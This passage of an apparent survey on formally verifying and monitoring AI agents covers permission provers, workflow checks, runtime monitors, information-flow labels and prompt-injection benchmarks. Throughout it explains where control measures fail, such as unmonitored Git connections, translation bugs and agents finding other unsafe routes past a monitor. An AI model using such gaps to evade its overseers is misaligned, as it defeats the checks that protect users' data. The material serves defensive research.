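One compromise is to let the assistant email outsiders until it reads its first file. This prevents leaks within a single run, but not across runs that share an inbox. In one run, the assistant could read the payroll file and email a summary to a colleague. In the next, it could find the summary in the inbox and forward it to a stranger without opening any file. The scaffold can prevent this by also blocking outside email once the assistant has read an internal message.

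Another compromise is to let the assistant answer customers with one of 16 fixed replies. Each reply carries at most four bits, so 100 replies carry at most 400 bits, or about 50 characters of text. Which customer the assistant answers, and when, can carry more information, so the scaffold has to fix those as well.

### Restricting the form of a tool call

Developers usually write restrictions on a tool's arguments as a schema, which lists the fields a call must have and the values each field may take. The scaffold can reject a finished call that breaks the schema, or it can stop the model from writing one. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) mentions two tools that do the latter, Guidance and Outlines. They turn a schema or grammar into a mask over the model's vocabulary, which removes every token that would make the output invalid.

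For example, if the schema lists ten permitted recipients, the model can only write tokens that continue one of those ten addresses in the recipient field. It cannot write an unlisted address there, even if it gives that address a probability of 99.99%.

Both approaches are sound for the form of a call if the checking code is correct, but they do not control what a free-text field means. A schema can cap a refund at €50 but cannot ensure that the customer deserves it. Schemas also apply to one call at a time, so this one allows a thousand refunds of €50 unless the scaffold keeps a running total.

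### Comparing permissions with a solver

Large systems have many rules about which requests to allow, and both people and AI agents edit these rules. Security engineers call a set of them a policy, which is different from the policy that selects an agent's next action.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier for rules in the Common Expression Language. The verifier translates the rules into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true. To prove a claim about all inputs, the verifier uses Z3 to search for an input that breaks it. The claim holds if Z3 proves that no such input exists.

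In one example, a rule allows network ports 80 and 443 in production systems only. Someone rewrites it without brackets:

is_prod and port = 80 or port = 443.

Computers apply "and" before "or", so the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. When a user asks whether the two versions are equivalent, the verifier returns a counterexample, a system outside production that uses port 443. Tests that covered only production systems would have missed it.

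The verifier returns "inconclusive" if an apparent violation depends on a custom function it cannot translate. Users can also save time by limiting how deeply it searches nested data. In bounded checking of this kind, a proof generally covers only data nested no deeper than the limit, so its soundness depends on the settings.

NVIDIA applies the same technique to agents whose permissions change as they work. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) traces the company's prover to earlier proofs at Amazon Web Services about the rules that control access to its servers, stored files and user accounts.

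OpenShell's *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike* describes a prototype of one part of the prover. The company first approves a maximum set of permissions. When someone proposes a new set, the prover asks whether there is an action *x* such that

candidate allows *x*, and maximum does not allow *x*.

Z3 searches for an action that the candidate allows but the maximum does not. An action consists of a program, a host, a port, a connection type, a method (such as reading or posting) and a path. If no such action exists, the candidate is within the maximum. Otherwise, Z3 returns an example.

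Suppose the maximum lets GitHub's command-line program read the issues, or bug reports, of one software project. A proposal to read issue 123 passes. A proposal to read everything under NVIDIA's account fails, and the prover returns as evidence a specific path that the maximum does not allow. Posting a new issue also fails. Rules often contain wildcards that match unlimited paths, so no list of test requests could settle these questions. Z3 can reason about the patterns directly.

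The prototype cannot yet model some rules, such as one that forbids something another rule allows. If it meets a rule it cannot model, or if Z3 cannot decide, it returns "unsupported", which the calling software must treat as a refusal. This keeps the prover sound for the permissions it models, but it also rejects some harmless proposals.

A proposal within the maximum may still include far more access than the task needs, so the prototype also scores what each proposal adds to the current permissions. Permission for one exact path scores 1 point, a wildcard that includes all subfolders adds 6 more, and replacing an inspected connection with an uninspected one adds 8 more. If a proposal may score at most 1 point, permission to read one more issue passes, while permission to read the whole account, at 7 points, does not. Z3 proves whether a proposal adds anything, but the point values are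 a matter of judgement. Many one-point proposals could still add up to broad access, so only the maximum limits the total.

Rules can also allow more than they appear to. Suppose the rules let an agent only read through GitHub's programming interface, but the agent's access key also permits writing. Git doesn't use that interface; it runs its own protocol inside an encrypted connection. If the rules let Git connect to GitHub without inspection, the read-only rule never applies, and the agent can upload changes. Each part works as designed, so finding the flaw requires considering the rules, the key and Git together. The prototype separately checks for uninspected connections to services for which the agent has credentials.

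Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, explains that OpenShell is adopting Cedar, a language for permission rules, partly because comparing two sets of Cedar rules is decidable, meaning that a procedure can always determine whether one set allows more than the other. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because Cedar rules are much simpler than general programs. Even a perfect comparison proves only that the new permissions are no wider than the maximum, so people still have to decide whether that maximum is safe.

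### Checking the order of steps

Some requirements concern the order of actions, such as a rule that a person must approve a payment before the agent makes it. Many agent frameworks let developers define this order as a workflow graph, which consists of steps (model calls, tool calls or human reviews) and the permitted transitions between them. Xavier and colleagues' tool, AgentProof, extracts this graph from programs written in four popular frameworks and checks it before the agent runs.

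To check that no payment can happen without a human review, AgentProof removes every human-review node from the graph and looks for a path from the start to the payment tool. If it finds none, every path from the start to the payment tool in the original graph goes through a review.

For more complicated rules, AgentProof builds a small automaton that tracks a run's progress toward satisfying or breaking the rule, then explores every reachable combination of a graph node and an automaton state. A workflow with 12 nodes and a rule with two states have at most 24 combinations, even if loops allow infinitely many runs. The basic structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

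Where the model chooses the next step, AgentProof follows every outgoing arrow in the graph. It again assumes that the model could output anything, which makes the method sound. Xavier and colleagues prove that if the search finds no violation, no path through the graph breaks the rule. Some of those paths may never occur in practice, so the search can raise false alarms, but Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often.

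The researchers tested AgentProof on 18 workflows that they had written themselves with typical mistakes. It found structural defects, such as a step with no way out, in five workflows and missing human review in ten. The results show that the tool can find such defects, but not how common they are in real agents. They also ran each workflow ten times with random choices. These runs did not catch a missing review of a drafted email, a violation that the graph search found.

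A proof about the graph may not hold for the agent if AgentProof misreads the program. In one framework, it identifies human reviews by looking for "human" in step names, so a review named "manager_approval" causes a false alarm. More seriously, it could mistake a model call named "summarise_human_feedback" for a human review and certify a workflow in which nobody approves anything.

The rules can also be weaker than they look. The payment check requires only one review before the payment tool, so a workflow would pass if it got approval for its first payment and then looped back to make others without approval.

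Another sample rule requires an approval to follow each deployment of new software. "Approval eventually follows" is a liveness property, so AgentProof checks a weaker safety property instead and reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before an approval. An agent that deploys once and stops without ever getting approval therefore passes the check. A developer who wants approval to come first needs a rule that forbids deployment until approval is given.

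### Finding loops that never stop

Agents can also get stuck in a loop that costs money on every pass. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an NVIDIA project. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a message asking for a real one and tries again. Nothing limits the number of attempts, and the conversation grows each time, so each attempt costs more than the last.

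Their tool, IAL-Scan, searches source code for such loops in four stages:

1. It translates programs written in eight agent frameworks into a common list of facts, such as model calls, tool calls, loops and limits.
2. It builds a graph of which steps can lead to which, including links that the framework creates behind the scenes.
3. It looks for cycles that the agent can reach and that contain a costly call or a growing store of data.
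4. It discards cycles that have an effective limit. A limit on an inner loop does not count if an outer loop can restart it forever.

A language model then reviews the remaining candidates and removes those that look harmless.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 projects with 33 million lines of code. The first four stages produced 340 candidates, and the language model reduced them to 74. The researchers checked these by hand and found 68 real failures, in 47 projects, and six false positives. The six false positives had limits that were hard to recognise, such as a default setting in the framework.

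Without the language model, 272 of the 340 reports (80%) would have been false. With it, 8% of reports were false, well below the level at which developers began to ignore Coverity.

IAL-Scan finds bugs but is not a sound analyser. It ignores frameworks it does not recognise and uses rules of thumb to dismiss loops that look ordinary. The language model's results also vary between runs. In three runs on the same candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the real failures.

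The researchers ran two other tools based on language models, checked their extra reports, and found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. But these tools examined only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had found a candidate, so nobody looked for misses in the other 6,285. A clean report from IAL-Scan therefore does not prove that an agent will stop.

Adding a limit to an agent is much easier than proving that it does not need one. To enforce a limit of 50 calls, the scaffold only has to count every model and tool call and refuse to make the 51st. All agents working on a task must share this counter. Otherwise, if an assistant with 50 steps can start a helper at each step, and each helper has 50 steps of its own, the total can reach 2,550 steps. If helpers can start more helpers, the total may have no limit.

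A spending limit works in a similar way. Before each call, the scaffold reserves the most the call could cost, and it refuses the call if that would take the total over budget. A scaffold that checks only what the agent has already spent can overshoot. If 30 calls start at once and each costs up to €0.20, the agent can exceed its budget by almost €6.

### What developers can prove before deployment

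The table applies to any model, provided that every action passes through the scaffold.

| Property | Provable before deployment? | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only permitted tools run | Yes | A fixed list of tools |
| Arguments have a permitted form | Yes | A schema that the scaffold enforces |
| Calls happen in a permitted order | Yes | A fixed workflow, or a rule that the scaffold enforces |
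| Steps and spending stay within limits | Yes | A shared counter and a maximum price for each call |
| Files and networks stay within reach limits | Yes | Enforcement outside the agent, and rules that the prover can model |
| File contents never reach outsiders | Only with severe restrictions | No free text to outsiders after the agent reads internal data |
| A message is true | No | – |

If a tool accepts any text, it also accepts false text, so there is no guarantee that what the agent writes will be true. A developer can sometimes avoid this problem by giving the model less to write. For example, when a customer asks for a price, the scaffold can copy it from the database into the email. The figure will then match the database whatever the model outputs, though the sentence around it may still be misleading.

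### Agents that write their own plans and programs

Many agents plan as they go instead of following a fixed workflow. They write programs and run them through a shell, a tool that executes any command. The workflow graph of such an agent may have only two main nodes, the model and the shell, with arrows in both directions, so it allows almost any order of actions. A list of permitted tools that includes a shell also rules out very little. The proofs remain correct, but they arguably establish almost nothing about what the agent will do.

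This objection is convincing for tool lists and call order, but much less so for limits on files, networks and computing time, because the operating system can impose these on any program the agent writes. NVIDIA states that OpenShell's controls stay in place when an agent runs generated code or starts other programs. Suppose the office assistant has a shell in a sandbox with no network access and only a read-only copy of the company's files. It can run any program, but if the sandbox works, it cannot email the payroll file or alter the original.

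The proof can also hold when permissions change during a task. If the first set of permissions is within the approved maximum, and the scaffold accepts a new set only when the prover shows that it is also within that maximum, the agent stays within the maximum after any number of changes. A feasible region for a neural controller works the same way. Xavier and colleagues suggest rechecking the graph after each change to a running workflow, which would add little delay at the speeds they measured.

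An agent can still do a lot of damage within its permissions. An assistant allowed to edit a shared folder, for example, could overwrite every file in it. Changing the tool can make a better property provable. If the tool always saves the previous version where the assistant cannot reach it, no edit can destroy a document, whatever the model outputs.

An agent is harder to bound when its job requires a dangerous combination of permissions. An assistant that answers customers' questions from company files must both read the files and write to outsiders. Under the assumption that the model may output anything, the scaffold cannot distinguish a correct answer from a leak. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while also capturing what requirements mean and keeping the agent useful. The company can have a person check each reply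 before it goes out, or build a scaffold that tracks where data came from during each run.

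## Tracking data and checking actions at run time

A proof made before deployment has to cover every run that the scaffold permits. A monitor, the part of a scaffold that checks each action just before it takes effect, only has to check the run in progress. The analysis of the office assistant raised an alarm because the assistant could read the payroll file and then email a stranger. A monitor can let the assistant email anyone until it opens a company file in that session, and block outside email from then on.

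### Attempts and effects

A simple monitor keeps a summary of the run so far. For the office assistant, the summary needs only one bit, which records whether the session has read a file. When the model proposes an action, the monitor checks whether its rule allows that action given the summary. If so, the scaffold carries out the action and the monitor updates the summary. Otherwise, the action has no effect and the summary stays the same.

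The monitor guarantees that no text the agent writes after reading a file reaches an outsider, however long the session and whatever the model outputs, provided that every action passes through the monitor. No such text has reached an outsider at the start of a session, and that remains true after each action because the monitor blocks the only kind of action that could change it.

The guarantee covers the actions the assistant carries out, but not the ones it attempts. The assistant may still try repeatedly to email the payroll file to a stranger. Proving that it never tries would require bounding the language model's possible outputs, which nobody can yet do for a full-size assistant.

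Blocking an email prevents it from leaking data, but blocking actions can also make an agent much less useful. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle transactions for customers, in which monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. They call this the verifier tax and warn that the finding rests on a single study.

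### Why monitors can enforce only safety properties

According to *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), Fred Schneider showed that a basic monitor can enforce exactly the safety properties. This is because a monitor observes only the run so far. If a property is not a safety property, such as the requirement that every request eventually gets a reply, some run violates it even though at every point the run could still have gone on to satisfy it. The monitor must either let that violation through or risk stopping an acceptable run.

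A deadline turns this requirement into a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it just by refusing actions, because the deadline can still pass without a reply. The monitor would have to act itself, perhaps by sending a standard reply after nine minutes, though that may satisfy the rule without helping the customer. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) mentions more powerful monitors, called edit automata, that can enforce more than safety properties because they can hold actions back and release them later.

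A monitor also cannot enforce requirements that compare several runs, as *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) points out for agent guardrails. An example is noninterference between the payroll file and outside emails. But a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies noninterference, such as forbidding the assistant to write to outsiders after it opens its first file in a session. The assistant then writes every outside email in that session before it sees any file's contents. This rule also blocks many harmless emails.

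### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control replaces the single bit with a label on each piece of data. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use two-part labels that record whether the source is trusted and whether the content is secret. When data are combined, the result is labelled untrusted if any input is untrusted, and secret if any input is secret.

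Suppose a user asks the assistant to answer a customer's question about the office's opening hours, and the assistant looks them up in the staff handbook.

| What the model reads | Its label | Label of everything read so far |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The customer's email | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The staff handbook | Trusted, secret | Untrusted, secret |

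Whatever the model writes next is labelled untrusted and secret. Costa and colleagues give two example rules for tool calls. An action with real consequences must come only from trusted data, and information may go only to people with permission to read it. The reply to the customer breaks both rules, so the monitor blocks it, even if it contains only the opening hours.

This false alarm has the same kind of cause as a loose bound on a neural network. The monitor cannot detect which parts of its input the model used, so it treats all of them as used. The label therefore over-approximates the reply's sources. Errors accumulate here too, because joining labels can only make them more restrictive. By the end of a long session, the monitor may label nearly everything the assistant writes as untrusted and secret.

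More detailed labels slightly reduce unnecessary blocking. Instead of marking data only as secret or not secret, a label can list who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one file, and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. The agent can then email the summary to Ben, which a two-valued label might have blocked.

Costa and colleagues prove that their labels enforce explicit secrecy, which means that for any fixed sequence of tool calls, changing the secret data cannot change what reaches public places. Explicit secrecy does not cover what an observer might infer from the assistant's choice of tool calls. They considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid public actions after any secret read, as the office assistant's session rule does.

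### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

One way to stop labels from spreading is to keep the data away from the planning model. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this with two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns structured data, such as a client's name taken from an email. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and CaMeL checks this record before each tool call.

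The privileged model never sees the emails, so nothing written in them can change the program. The program handles the data safely only if people write correct rules for each tool and the tracking software works as intended. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar agent that runs on a formally verified interpreter, and reports gaps in CaMeL's protection found by comparing the two.

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides data selectively. If a tool returns something that would make the session's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about them. If the answer can only be yes or no, the untrusted text influences the plan by at most one bit, and a company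 may decide to accept that much influence.

Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) environments. In the attack version, the data that tools return contains hostile instructions, and the benchmark checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Costa and colleagues measured how many tasks an agent based on GPT-4o completed without attacks.

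| Environment | No protection | Labels and rules alone | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Labels and rules alone cut average task completion across the four environments from 84% to 42%, and hiding data raised it to 50%. On travel tasks, FIDES did worse than labels alone because GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

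Under attack, the unprotected agent carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks. FIDES carried out 21 with its rules switched off and none with them on. These counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, FIDES had three failures with the rules on.

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, whereas a company would have to label its data before knowing the attacks. The experiment therefore supports the claim that FIDES enforces its rules when the labels are right, but it does not test whether people can label data correctly.

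Not all the lost tasks are false alarms in the usual sense. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A rule against letting untrusted text choose actions is meant to prevent this, so better tracking would not help unless someone could establish that the file is trustworthy.

A more permissive rule can keep the agent more useful. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that records which events may have influenced which others. Its example rule blocks a message only if it goes outside, depends on untrusted input and carries secret data. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded about as rarely as under information-flow control, while the agent completed substantially more tasks. The rule is aimed at hostile instructions, so it would not stop the assistant if it misunderstood a trusted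 request and sent the payroll file to a customer.

Permissions tailored to each tool can also work well. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compares two such systems, Progent and APC. No tested attack succeeded against either, and under attack both completed about 59% of banking tasks and between 86% and 89% of office tasks. But the Progent rules were written by hand, and the APC figures assume a person is available to approve some calls.

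### Agents that remember earlier requests

Labels also have to persist between sessions, or a saved summary of the payroll file would no longer count as secret. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) designed a system that stores each result with its label. When a new request arrives, the planning model receives only a description of the stored results, not their contents.

SPA also does most of the checking before the run. The planning model writes a complete plan for each request in a small language with six kinds of step, such as calling a tool, choosing between two branches or repeating a step for each item in a list. A checker then computes the labels for the whole plan, including both sides of every branch. If a branch depends on untrusted data, every action inside it counts as untrusted, so SPA covers some of the indirect influence that explicit secrecy leaves out. No tool runs until the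 plan passes, and if it fails, the request ends.

This is a static proof about one short program rather than everything the assistant might do. It guarantees that an accepted plan sends data only where the labels allow, provided that people have set the labels and the rules for each tool correctly.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version they adapted so that each task takes several requests. They used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, so their figures are not comparable with those for FIDES.

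| Test | Tasks completed without label checks | With label checks | Attack success without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In two of the runs behind the 0.2%, AgentDojo counted an attack as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan.

In 949 attempted attacks on single requests, the label checks stopped only four that would otherwise have succeeded, and they reduced usefulness by 24 percentage points. Fixing the plan before reading any untrusted data had already prevented nearly all the attacks. The result probably understates the labels' value because, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge, the attack they used is a weak test of whether hostile data can sit in storage and cause harm later. Usefulness fell mainly because many ordinary tasks feed outside information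 into an action that requires trusted data, which stopped about 53% of the runs with label checks.

### Rules about the order of events

Other monitors check what has happened earlier in the run. A typical rule, written in temporal logic, is

□ ∀x (delete(x) → ◆ approved(x)),

which means that whenever the agent deletes something, somebody must have approved that deletion at an earlier point. This is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it.

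*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five rules of this type to recorded runs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from tool calls that each look harmless alone. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs. On the STAC records, a formally verified monitor and two others gave identical verdicts, so the verdicts almost certainly depend on the rules rather than the monitor. Because no agent was running, the study could not show how an agent would respond to a refused call, or how many tasks it would fail to complete.

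The high false-alarm rate is partly due to the benchmark's design. Each AgentDojo run has only one message from the user, so the user has no chance to approve anything. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore forbids all payments, and the rules flagged 79.2% of harmless banking runs. In τ-bench, where agents serve airline and retail customers, 52.5% of recorded runs contain an explicit approval before the agent changes anything. The same rules might raise far fewer false alarms there, but τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to test detection.

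Rules that use more of the recorded data are more precise. One rule flags a payment only if the payee has never appeared in the user's account data. Compared with flagging every payment that lacked an approval, this rule cut false alarms from 11 to 6 in 25 harmless banking runs, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The rule depends on a trustworthy record of past payees. A stricter version, which accepts only payees returned by a lookup the agent made, detected as many attacks and raised no more false alarms.

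*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses temporal logic to make agents follow procedures, such as running a search before answering. Before each tool call, it checks the run so far with the proposed call added. This check can't enforce a rule such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation", so AgentLTL scores such rules after the run ends.

The experiments covered seven language models and 12 kinds of workflow, using artificial tools that do simple arithmetic. One setting blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the model, but allows the call if the model tries it again, so it does not guarantee compliance. This setting improved compliance for five of the seven models and slightly reduced it for two strong ones. It raised the share of correct answers by about two percentage points on average. A stricter setting ends the run after repeated violations. It gave the worst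 results for four of the seven models because they had no chance to recover.

Elkoussy and Perez also trained a small model, using its compliance score as part of the reward. On workflows not seen in training, its compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points and its accuracy by 38. Training like this can reduce how often an agent attempts forbidden actions, which a monitor does not do. But the improvement is a measured average, so it does not rule out a violation on the next run.

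### Tether: proving the rules and testing the rest

When an agent can run any command, a monitor first has to work out what each command does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this by running the command on a disposable layer over the file system and holding back its network requests. It records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

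Suppose an agent may upload a public status report but not the company's inventory. It uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second, because the copy has made the report file sensitive. The label on the agent's working memory does not change, since the agent never read the inventory. The agent can still upload other public files, which a single label for the whole session would have prevented.

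Sistla and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove seven properties of their 24-rule policy, including that secret data never leaves the local machines and that the agent never gains extra privileges after seeing untrusted data. The proofs hold for any number of abstract actions in any order. A language model helps write the proofs, but Lean checks every step, so their validity doesn't depend on the model being right.

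The translation from system calls to abstract actions has no such proof. No method can always determine from a program's system calls exactly how data moved through it, so Tether over-approximates. If a program reads one file and later writes another, Tether assumes that data passed from the first to the second. A bug in the translation could still make Tether miss a transfer and apply the policy to the wrong actions.

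The researchers therefore tested the translation in two ways. One was fuzzing, or testing with many generated inputs. Their fuzzer generates a series of file operations whose correct labels it knows, carries them out with randomly chosen commands, and checks whether Tether reaches the same labels and verdict. The researchers also had a language model try to defeat Tether on ten tasks. The model succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third, after the researchers had fixed the bugs they found. The translation needed its own tests because proofs about the abstract actions would have been just as valid for the early version.

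Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for software agents. Where Tether could trace every action, it stopped all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. They compared this with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command. With its default settings, Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave it Tether's formal rules verbatim, with a brief explanation of the policy language, it wrongly blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs, a lower rate than Tether's, but caught 89.2% of the attacks.

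Tether's results may somewhat overstate its performance, because the researchers refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks. The results also apply only to actions that Tether can trace. It cannot yet follow data through databases or background processes, although a stricter policy can block these altogether. Rules about where data may go also cannot settle 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, because those runs require a judgement about content, such as whether a permitted change to a program is malicious.

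Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from changes to protected files that the task had not asked for, and 17 from reads of sensitive files. A search through the whole disk, for example, opens every file, so Tether treats the agent as having read the secret ones. Attacks are rare in ordinary use. If one run in 1,000 were an attack and Tether caught them all, a false-alarm rate of 4.7% would mean that about 47 of every 48 blocked runs were harmless. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could ask the user in some of these cases instead of refusing.

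## Whether the proof describes the deployed system

The proofs about Tether's rules were valid even while bugs in its translation of system calls let attacks through. Any proof can fail its users in this way, because it concerns a mathematical description of a system, while the users run the system itself. To get from "a verifier has proved this property" to "the agent will not cause this harm", one needs four premises:

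1. The verifier is correct, so whatever it reports as proved is true.
2. The network or program that it analysed behaves like the one in use.
3. The hardware, the operating system and the other components behave as the proof assumes.
4. The property rules out the harm that people want to prevent.

If each of the four premises has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 81% if they are independent and at least 80% otherwise. The 95% is only an illustration, but it shows how a mathematically correct proof can leave considerable doubt about the agent.

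### Bugs in verifiers

A sound method can have an unsound implementation. Ladner and colleagues list the results that counted as incorrect in the main track of the 2026 verification competition.

| Tool | Instances solved | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
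| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

The other five tools, including PyRAT and the AI-written Vibecheck, had none.

These figures include both wrong proofs and claimed violations without a valid counterexample. Most of Agate's errors are probably of the second kind. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid, and Agate received no credit for any counterexample. Such a bug causes false warnings, which anyone can detect by running the network on the supposed counterexample. Wrong proofs are more dangerous, and the list includes only those that a tool refuted with a counterexample.

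Researchers can check verifiers for wrong proofs by building networks for which they already know the answer. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks to give wrong outputs on a few chosen inputs and correct outputs on most others, so that adversarial attacks rarely find the chosen ones. Its 26 networks contain 206 hidden counterexamples. If a verifier reports a property as proved despite one of these counterexamples, it must have a bug. The benchmark revealed bugs in three well-known verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Kaulen and colleagues included a version with only false properties in the 2025 competition.

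A benchmark of false properties cannot show whether a verifier reports violations that do not exist. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, therefore built networks that are robust by design. One of their designs feeds the same number *s* to two ReLUs with different constants added:

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b > c.

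This difference is never negative, because ReLU never decreases. The network averages many such differences, adds a positive constant, and uses the result as the score for the correct label. Every other label scores zero, so the network always outputs the correct one.

A verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately may fail to prove this. If *s* lies between −1 and 1, with *b* = ½ and *c* = 0, the intervals for the two ReLUs are [0, 1.5] and [0, 1], which give a lower bound of −1 on the difference, although its true minimum is 0. Adding more pairs can make the problem harder without changing the answer. Troxell and colleagues used networks like these to find several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug in popular verifiers.

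Sampling can also reveal bugs in a verifier. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results fall within the bounds it computed. A single value outside them proves the bounds are wrong. But the check can miss a bug that affects only a few inputs, and ACT still had ten incorrect results.

### Proofs that another program can check

A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to write out its reasoning so that a separate, simpler program can check it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) explains why proofs are harder to check than counterexamples. Checking a counterexample only requires running the network on it, while checking a proof requires going through every case into which the verifier split the problem.

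For the absolute-value network, the proof that *y* never exceeds 1.5 could consist of DeepPoly's upper lines for the two ReLUs, whose sum is 1. The checker confirms that neither line falls below its ReLU for any *x* between −1 and 1, then adds the lines. It would reject a line that a bug in the verifier had made too low. Because the check does not depend on how the verifier found the lines, people have to trust only the checker, which can be much shorter than the verifier.

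Writing out every case uses a lot of memory, and verification is slower because the verifier must turn off any optimisation the proof format does not support. Elboher and colleagues suggest first merging neurons with similar bounds to get a smaller network. One proof then shows that the smaller network has the property, and another shows that its outputs include all those of the original. They describe this design but leave its evaluation to future work.

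Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a longer-term goal for the competition. For now, anyone who relies on its "holds" verdicts has to trust the tools.

### How the order of addition can change the answer

Even a correct verifier usually analyses an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each step. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so it cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. Under the usual rounding rule, the computer stores 2⁵³ instead. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order:

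(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so the same thing happens with 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Double precision gives the correct result for that sum in either order.

Graphics processors split a long sum into parts and add them in parallel. The order of addition can depend on the hardware and software, and can change from one run to the next.

PyRAT can round every bound outwards, but this ensures only that the proof is sound for the idealised network. Suppose a verifier calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 in that order. It gets the interval [1, 1] without any rounding, and proves that the sum is at least ½. If the deployed program adds the 1 before subtracting, it returns 0. If the verifier had used the program's order, it would have rounded 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ and up to 2⁵³ + 2. Subtracting 2⁵³ would then have given [0, 2], which includes both answers.

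In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the idealised network, and practically sound if it correctly bounds the deployed one. They tested several well-known verifiers on networks whose behaviour depended on the precision or order of the calculations, and none correctly bounded the deployed networks.

The researchers designed these networks to mislead verifiers, and differences in ordinary networks are usually much smaller. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error in a sum of *n* numbers, whatever the order, to about

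(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where *u* is the largest relative error from one rounding. For 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, this is about 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision and 0.06 in single precision. A property that holds by a wide margin may therefore survive a change of order, although errors can build up over many layers. If it holds by only a millionth, as some disputed properties in the 2025 competition did at best, the order could decide the result. And if someone hostile supplied the network, a wide margin for the idealised network would offer little protection.

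The analysis by Szász and colleagues points to deterministic deployment as the remedy. If the program always performs the same additions in the same order, and interval analysis follows that order with the same precision, the resulting bounds are sound for the deployed network too. Fixing the order may slow the network down, because parallel hardware gains some of its speed by not waiting for one particular sum before starting another. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which uses a fixed number of digits after the point and can put a known limit on rounding errors.

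The 2026 competition checked every counterexample in one fixed software environment. This makes the results reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid in one environment and invalid in another.

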